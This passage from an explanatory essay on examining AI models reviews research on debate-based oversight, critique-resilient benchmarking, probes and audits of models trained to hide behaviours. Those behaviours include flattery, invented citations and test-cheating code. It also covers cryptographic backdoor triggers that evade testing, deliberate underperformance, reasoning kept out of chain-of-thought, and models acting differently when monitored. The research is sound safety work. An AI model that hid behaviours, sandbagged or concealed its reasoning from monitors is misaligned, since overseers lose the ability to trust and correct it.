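In early experiments, debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that this advantage shrank when judges could read the text too, so some of it had come from debaters quoting useful passages. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four oversight games and found that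 debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill. Success rates fell in all four games as the supervised system got stronger.

An examiner usually faces the harder situation, where she can see the full answer but can't easily tell whether it is right. Elasky and colleagues studied this situation with 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives no credit for always returning the same verdict.

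Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. In one of the three, Gemini 3 Flash judged solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and debate raised the judge's score by 14 points. Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, compared with 62.5% for Pro. Debate helped mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

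In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the objection instead of just reporting it. Neither was true in the other two pairings. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an examiner can test for both conditions on questions with known answers before relying on a critic. The examiner may also be able to skip the back-and-forth of debate, since one written critique gave nearly all the benefit.

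*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) included 507 human judges across five experiments. Judges chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
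| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. People improved the most, but ended only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy didn't help them. Combining several people's weighted votes raised accuracy on medical questions from 45.8% to 65.3%, which still leaves about a third of the answers wrong.

Some judges may do better if the models cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, while stronger judges did 2.8% and 3.7% worse. But agreement between models is poor evidence when they share errors, and weak judges are the least able to notice those errors.

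Training models through debate could make debate a less reliable test. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which models trained this way got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. An examiner who uses debate only for testing avoids that training pressure, unless the developer has already trained the model on similar judges.

### Benchmarking without an answer key

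Most debate research asks whether a judge can get one answer right. Marro and colleagues use a similar procedure to rank models, and have the models write the questions as well. They designed it for what they call the post-comprehension regime, in which at least one of these conditions holds:

- People can't reliably write questions hard enough for the best models.
- They have no answer key and can't practically verify one that a model proposes.
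- They can't judge a complete answer.
- They can't tell whether a question is hard or just badly posed.

Their method, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, counts an answer as correct if no critic has produced a specific error that stands up to checking. It works like this:

1. A model, the questioner, writes a question and answers it. Every other model looks for faults in both. If even one objection holds, the question is thrown out.
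2. Another model answers the question. If it gives up, the questioner wins.
3. The questioner either accepts the answer, in which case the answering model wins, or alleges a specific error. It may also allege that a part is too unclear to check.
4. The two models argue for up to five turns each, and the remaining models vote on the allegation.
5. If the vote isn't unanimous, people decide. They look at the alleged error and don't have to certify the whole answer.

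The results go into a model that gives the chance that an answer survives:

P(answer survives) = logistic(β − α − δ)

Here β is the answering model's strength, α is the questioner's, and δ is how much harder this question is than the questioner's usual ones. This is the Rasch model with difficulty split into two parts, so nobody has to label the questions by difficulty in advance.

Marro and colleagues ran this on eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote one question per area, for a total of 352, and the other seven models answered each question. Screening out faulty questions left 1,897 of the 2,464 answers. The four strongest models produced a valid question in every area, while GPT-3.5 did so in only 8, even with five attempts per area. Having a model write the questions therefore helps only if it is good enough at writing them.

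The strengths predicted 92% of held-out results, compared with 65% for a baseline that used only the overall rate. Their rank correlations with three mathematics contests were between 0.82 and 0.85. These figures were easier to reach because four of the models are far stronger than the other four. On one contest, the strong models scored 89–96% and the weak ones 6–20%. Sorting the models into these two groups and ordering each group at random would give an average correlation of 0.76. The contests can't show whether the method ranks the best models correctly, because those models score nearly the same on them.

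The models' skill at setting questions had a correlation of only 0.69 with their skill at answering them. Llama 4 Maverick ranked higher at answering than at setting questions, while GPT-4o ranked higher at setting them. The correlation is imprecise because it comes from eight models, but it suggests that an examiner shouldn't assume the model that answers best is also the best at testing others.

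The questioner's score also combines two skills, writing questions and finding errors in the answers. If the questioner finds no error, the question may have been easy or the questioner may have missed a mistake. Marro and colleagues considered scoring the two skills separately but gave up the idea because the results can't distinguish these explanations. A low score therefore doesn't show whether a questioner needs to write better questions or get better at checking answers.

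### Whether the limit moves to checking

If models write the questions, checking should become the bottleneck. Consistent with this, Marro and colleagues called human labelling their primary constraint, and they spent all 90 hours of it on disputes.

But very few disputes reached people. Questioners accepted 1,201 answers and alleged mistakes in about 620. The panels of models settled all but 44 of those. Including objections to the questions themselves and earlier trial runs, people judged 186 claims, at about 29 minutes per claim. That is half the time it took to produce one examination question in Hong Kong. If cardiology worked the same way, the physician could settle two disputes in her hour. Since only about one answer in 43 needed a person's ruling, her two rulings would complete the assessment of about 86 answers, compared with the twelve she can assess by reading them herself.

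Marro and colleagues also replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models. The rankings barely changed, correlating with the original at 0.98 or higher even when GPT-3.5 decided. They conclude that weak judges can be reliable when they rule on narrow claims. Their evidence is thin because people had decided only 44 of the 1,897 results, so changing a few of those 44 could hardly have altered the ranking.

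The paper also reports that GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7% of questions correctly, yet a much stronger model agreed with 95.3% of its critiques. The F1 score of 0.976 is possible only if nearly all of these agreements were that an answer was wrong. The agreement rate therefore shows that the errors GPT-3.5 alleged were usually real, but not how many it missed.

In the replacement test, the ranking stayed almost the same without human adjudicators, so another 90 hours of their time on the same disputes would probably have improved it very little. Human checking took the most labour, but it doesn't seem to have been what limited the ranking.

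Undetected errors are a more likely candidate, because nobody checks an answer that no model objects to. To find them, Marro and colleagues had a stronger model compare 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same questions. In 160 pairs (4.2%), the answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. Contradictions were common in pairs that included GPT-3.5 (14.5–18.3%) and almost absent between the four strongest models (at most 0.4%). The low rate among strong models is reassuring only if they make different mistakes, since two models that make the same mistake would not contradict each other.

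This matters more to the physician than the hours saved, because if every model leaves out the kidneys, no critic flags the omission to her and the answer counts as correct. She could guard against this by reading a few random undisputed answers. She could also plant known mistakes in some answers and count how many the critics find. If they find 15 out of 20, they probably miss about a quarter of mistakes of that kind.

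### Subjects without local errors

Marro and colleagues limit their method to subjects in which a wrong answer contains an error that someone can verify from a short excerpt. A false step or a counterexample can show the error in mathematics, and a failing test can show it in a program. But a mathematical claim that something exists may come without an example to check. The method is least suited to questions of taste or value, and Marro and colleagues leave open whether it could work for ethics, creative writing or policy analysis.

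An AI critic can help people check only some medical advice. It can point to a wrong dose, a misquoted trial or a contraindication on the drug's label, and a person can look each of these up. But neither the critic nor the hospital's records can show whether another drug would have worked better. Nor can a critic show whether a forecast is right until the event happens.

An answer can also mislead without saying anything false. Suppose a model describes a treatment's benefits in four paragraphs and its main danger in half a sentence near the end. A critic can object to the emphasis, but the judge has no false line to check. The judge has to weigh the whole answer, which takes the medical knowledge that delegation was supposed to make unnecessary.

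## What access to a model's internals adds

When a model recommends dabigatran without mentioning the kidneys, its answer alone doesn't show whether it has learned of the danger. With white-box access, the physician could look for that information in the model's activations, but she couldn't simply read it there, because a language model computes thousands of numbers for each word at every layer, and no single number stands for "kidneys".

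### How a probe works

A probe is a small program that predicts something about a text, such as whether an answer is correct, from the activations a model computes while processing it. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(correct) = logistic(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + c)

Here the h's are the activations at one layer, the w's are the weights and c is a constant. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, and c were 0. An answer that produced activations of 1.5 and 1 would have a total of 2, which means an 88% chance of being correct. An answer that produced 0.5 and 2 would have a total of −1, or a 27% chance.

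To find the weights, the examiner has to train the probe:

1. She collects questions, each with an answer she knows to be right and one she knows to be wrong.
2. She runs the model on every question-answer pair and records the activations.
3. A standard statistical procedure finds the weights that best separate the right answers from the wrong ones.
4. She repeats this for each layer and keeps the layer that does best on a second set of labelled questions.

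Once a probe is trained, the examiner can use it on questions it has not seen. But training it takes labelled questions, so it uses some of the limited supply that it might help her save. A probe trained on drug doses also may not work on heart tracings, in which case she would need new labelled questions for each subject.

### Facts that a model contains but doesn't state

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used a probe to test whether models contain facts missing from their answers. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and measured the model's knowledge by how often the correct answer got the higher score. They computed some scores from the model's outputs alone and one from the probe. If the probe ranked more pairs correctly than any output-based score, they counted the difference as hidden knowledge.

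One of their questions asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. With two correct answers and four incorrect ones, there were eight pairs to rank:

| How the answers were scored | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| The model's chance of writing the answer | 3 of 8 |
| The same chance, adjusted for the answer's length | 2 of 8 |
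| The model's chance of saying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 8 of 8 |

Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with three small open models and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and another language model graded them. The probe measured more knowledge than the best output-based score for every model and every type of fact, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

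For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the list. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. More sampling would hardly have helped an examiner here, because the last few hundred answers were nearly all repeats or very unlikely.

However, the probe could only recognise a correct answer that somebody had supplied. When it picked the best of the model's own 1,000 answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the correct answer was added to the list, accuracy rose to 32.0%. A physician with an answer key can supply the correct answer, but the hospital manager couldn't use such a probe to get cardiology knowledge he lacks out of the model.

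The comparison also favours the probe, which had about 2,000 labelled questions for training and another 200 for choosing the layer. The output-based scores had no training, so part of the 40% gap may come from the extra questions rather than from access to the internals. In every setting, asking the model whether a given answer was correct also revealed more knowledge than measuring how likely it was to write that answer. For Llama, asking this way recovered most of what the probe found. An examiner without the weights should therefore try asking the model to judge answers as well as give them before concluding that it is hiding something.

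The labelled questions required little work because the researchers took them from a public database. The physician has no such database for cardiology, but she might generate true and false statements from drug labels instead of writing thousands of questions herself.

### Secrets that models were trained to keep

Researchers can compare kinds of access more directly by training a model to hide something and then seeing which tools uncover it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three types of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and the third gave advice that fitted the user's gender. A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret.

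Two of their tools read the activations. The logit lens converts the activations partway through the network into the words the model would most likely write if it stopped there. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. Both tools helped the auditor, but the same information taken from the original model, before the secret training, generally didn't help, so the tools were detecting the secret.

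The most successful tools needed access only to the model's inputs and outputs. With prefilling, the examiner writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. In a related method, the model writes the user's next message, which can get around training that applies only to the model's own replies. When the prompts asked for the secret directly, an auditor using these methods identified the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The white-box tools also improved on guessing from the reply alone, but by less. Almost nothing worked on the secret word, although asking for it in another language helped.

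White-box tools did worse partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, and its activations may then contain no trace of it. So even an examiner with full access has to ask something that makes the model use the information. The physician would learn more from activations recorded while the model chose a drug for a patient with failing kidneys than from those recorded while it answered a general question about dabigatran.

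The methods had unequal resources in the tests with direct questions, where a black-box method got a fresh response from the model while the white-box tools worked from the existing exchange. The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for and saw only one exchange at a time. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable model might have found these secrets through ordinary conversation, so the experiment can't show that an examiner needs either kind of tool.

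The training can easily skew the result. In an earlier version, the researchers trained the secret-word and gender models only on secret-related examples. This left such strong traces in the activations that white-box tools were unrealistically good at finding the word. The researchers corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation.

Prefilling also requires the developer's permission, because an examiner using an ordinary chat window can't write the beginning of the model's reply. Allowing prefilling gives her far less access than sharing the weights would.

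### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Human teams have also audited models. In a 2025 experiment led by Samuel Marks, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to hide this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams auditing the model found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of their tools from skill or luck, and a team that knows the answer can't try again with different access.

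Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a program as the auditor, which they could run as often as they liked. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models, for instance, flattered Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally, and others invented citations about AI safety. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model, either mildly or more strongly, not to confess its behaviour.

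The auditing program, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It wrote 25,000 tokens (word fragments) in each investigation and then made ten guesses, any of which could count as a success. Each condition had 16 runs per model.

| What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a black-box tool, with the auditor writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
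| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and the user's-message method, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat and continuing a plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Chat and "honesty steering", which alters the activations | 22.3% |

The auditor had the same black-box tools with and without the helper. The helper supplied many more prompts and more varied ones, and success rose by 17 to 23 percentage points. This is close to a direct test of easing the limit on questions while keeping access to the model the same. Part of the gain came from using plain-text continuation at all, since the auditor never tried it in two-thirds of the runs where it could have.

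White-box access helped less. Averaged over all 56 models, the success rate with the five white-box tools was almost the same as with chat alone. That average includes honesty steering, which lowered the success rate because it made models report faults they didn't have. The other four tools raised success by about 3 points on average.

The results behind these averages varied widely between models. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, the white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Plain-text continuation succeeded on more than 80% of the models that had learned from documents, perhaps because continuing a document resembles the way they were trained. Its overall rate was 58%, so it must have succeeded on only about 31% of the models that had learned from conversations.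 When these models also had the stronger training, no tool, with or without access to the model's internals, beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

The limits on the auditor's own writing were equal, but the helper's calls and the model's extra answers were not counted, so the total budgets were not equal. The white-box tools were also at a disadvantage because three of the five read activations from the same 50 general prompts and could reveal only what those prompts brought up. Nobody tested these tools with the helper's more varied prompts, so the experiment can't show how much internal access would add for an examiner who already has good questions.

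The auditor often failed even when it had useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder identified features related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but thinking of the right one is hard. A programmer who knew this form of cheating might have connected the clue to it.

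Extra evidence could also distract the auditor. When it received summaries of another auditing program's conversations with the model, it asked the model about a third as many questions as usual. It found some behaviours more often but missed others it normally found, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

In other cases, the model's internals gave the auditor the clue it needed. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the auditor found this in 1 of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder, it saw features about AI governance, asked about particular policies, and succeeded in 8 runs. With a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 using either of two black-box tools with a helper, so it could also get the clue without access to the internals.

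These audits looked for hidden behaviour rather than measuring competence. The researchers had implanted every behaviour through brief extra training, which may leave clearer traces than behaviour a model learns over its whole training. That should have helped the white-box tools, but they still performed worse than varied questions.

### Faults that clever questions can't find sooner

The behaviours in these audits appear in conversation if the auditor raises the right subject, whereas Srivastava analyses faults that no subject would bring out.

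An examiner who suspects that a model is weak on kidney patients can ask about more of them, and each answer helps her choose the next question. This works because such faults cluster. Srivastava constructs a model whose faults do not cluster, using a hash function, a fixed rule that gives every possible input a random-looking number between 0 and 1. The model misbehaves only when that number is below ε. Finding an input that causes no trouble doesn't help the examiner predict which other inputs would. Every new question therefore has the same chance ε of exposing the fault, however carefully she chose it, and the chance that at least one of m questions does so is at most mε. If ε is 1 in 10,000, forty follow-up questions have at most a 0.4% chance of exposing the fault.

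A fault like this is normally just as rare in use. In the worst case, the examiner's average error in estimating the model's risk is at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

where L is how much worse the model does on triggering inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε at 1 in 10,000, L at 1 and 1,000 questions, this is about 2 in 100,000. The physician's estimate of how good the model usually is would hardly suffer. The fault matters to her only if a single failure would be a catastrophe.

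Cryptography makes it possible for a model to have a fault that almost never appears in tests but appears constantly in use. Srivastava's construction relies on a trapdoor one-way function, f, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, a message x and a code π, and the model misbehaves when f(π) = x. Anyone with the key can trigger the fault for any message by working out the right code. An examiner without the key has to guess the code. If it has 128 bits, each guess has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of being right, so no feasible number of questions would distinguish this model from a safe one. The construction assumes that trapdoor one-way functions exist, which is a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography.

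It also depends on keeping f from the examiner. If she could compute f, she could choose any code, calculate the matching message and trigger the fault with her first question. The model must contain f to check its inputs, so an examiner with the weights might in principle extract it. This is the clearest case for white-box access, because it could replace an impossible number of questions with one. But finding f among billions of weights would be hard. According to Srivastava, such a trigger would leave none of the regular patterns in the weights or activations that some existing detection methods rely on.

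Someone would have to build this fault deliberately. Srivastava doesn't suggest that ordinary training produces it, so the result should worry examiners who distrust the developer or someone else who had access to the model during training more than those looking for honest mistakes.

### What the white-box guarantee requires

Srivastava also calculates how many samples would be enough for an examiner who has a probe that detects triggering inputs. The quality of the probe, γ, is the share of triggering inputs that it flags plus the share of ordinary inputs that it correctly leaves alone, minus 1. Coin flips have a quality of 0 and a perfect probe has a quality of 1. To estimate the model's risk in use to within ε_R, with at most a probability η of missing by more, his stated bound is

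m ≥ 18 / (γ²ε_R²) × ln(12/η)

A probe that correctly classifies 75% of triggering inputs and 75% of ordinary ones has a γ of 0.5. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the fraction is 18 / (0.25 × 0.01) = 7,200 and the logarithm is about 5.48, which gives roughly 39,500 samples. The examiner needs that many inputs from real use and the same number from testing, about 79,000 in total.

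The 39,500 samples estimate the overall risk to within ten percentage points, which is far too coarse to detect a one-in-10,000 fault. They aren't comparable to the 30,000 random questions that give a 95% chance of catching such a fault, because those questions only have to expose it once. Estimating the risk to within 0.0001 would raise the bound a millionfold, to about 39 billion samples.

Srivastava also lets the white-box examiner draw inputs from real use, an advantage that is unrelated to the weights and that his black-box examiner lacks. If the black-box examiner could draw these inputs and score the model's answers, 185 inputs would give the same precision without any probe, by a standard inequality he uses elsewhere in the paper. Even the cryptographic fault would be obvious, since every input from real use triggers it in his construction.

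In one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car is tested on data with hardly any snow and then bought by someone in a snowy region. Suppose it snows on 1 in every 1,000 test drives and on all of the owner's drives, and the car either always fails in snow or always handles it perfectly. After 100 test drives, any estimate of the owner's risk has, in the worst case, an average error of at least 23 percentage points. Reading the car's activations might reduce that error, but test drives in snow would also reduce it. Likewise, the physician may learn more from a sample of her own clinic's patients than from the model's weights.

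The bound also assumes that a working probe exists and that the examiner knows how good it is. To measure the share of triggering inputs that the probe flags, she needs some triggering inputs, and if she had those, she would already have found the fault.

### When more questions make the wrong answer look more certain

More questions help less when a model answers below its ability or behaves differently under test. Suppose a model could answer 80% of cardiology questions correctly but answers only 60% correctly under test. After 20 questions, the physician would estimate its score at 60%, give or take 21 points, a range that barely includes 80%. After 4,000 questions, the margin would be 1.5 points, and she would be confident in an estimate about 20 points below the model's ability.

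An improbable pattern of answers can reveal that a model's behaviour has changed unevenly, but not that the model is doing somewhat worse on everything. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

Here the physician has a better reason to want the activations. If the model works out the right answer before giving a wrong one, a probe might still rank the right answer first. But the probe may have nothing to find if the model decides to give a poor answer without working out a good one, as with the refusals that Cywiński and colleagues studied. She would also need to know that the model was not holding back on the questions she used to train the probe.

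### Reasoning that models don't write down

For the past few years, many models have written out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they reply. This gives examiners an easier way to see how a model reaches its answers. A physician who can read the reasoning may learn, without asking another question or examining the weights, that the model considered the kidneys and decided not to mention them.

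The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports that this text is becoming less informative. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some have weakened faster than they expected.

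One measure is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any working. The researchers express difficulty as the time a strong student in mathematics competitions would need. The best model they had tested earlier could solve problems of about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra could solve problems of about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Choosing a drug dose for a patient with failing kidneys probably takes a doctor much less than 40 minutes. If medical reasoning is similar to mathematics in this respect, such a model could consider the kidneys without mentioning them. The physician could then no longer assume that a model that didn't mention the kidneys had failed to consider them.

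Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though this remains difficult over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use. 凤凰网科技 reports that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

The trend is likely to continue, because it is tied to how models improve. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that unwritten reasoning in OpenAI's models improves as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and reducing it is the main aim of initial training. Some changes to a model's design also improved unwritten reasoning, while later training by trial and error, and training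 on text from other models, could make a model better at controlling what it writes. The researchers call their measures of these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for how easily a model can be monitored, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence linking perplexity to unwritten reasoning and asks all leading developers to publish how the two are related in their own models.

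So opacity is increasing for reasons unrelated to the supply of questions. An examiner who used to read the model's reasoning must now either ask more follow-up questions or use tools that read activations. The audits above give little reason to think that those tools can yet replace the written reasoning.

### What outside evaluators can see

Developers have started to give some outsiders much more access. In a pilot exercise in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). The raw reasoning is still only what the models write down, so access to it will become less useful if they write down less.

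In October, Anthropic went further and gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. The company wants outside evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does and to publish their conclusions.

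This access mainly reduces the opacity that comes from secrecy, but it also helps evaluators choose their questions. If a physician with an hour to test a model learned that its training had included very few cases of kidney disease, she could focus her questions there. A better assessment would therefore not show whether secrecy or the choice of questions had limited the evaluators. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

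Three weeks later, under the new arrangement, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Nobody could have learned this by questioning a model, however many questions they asked. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. Readers of the public version must largely take METR's word for what that evidence showed.

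Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible explanations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about how to interpret it as a whole.
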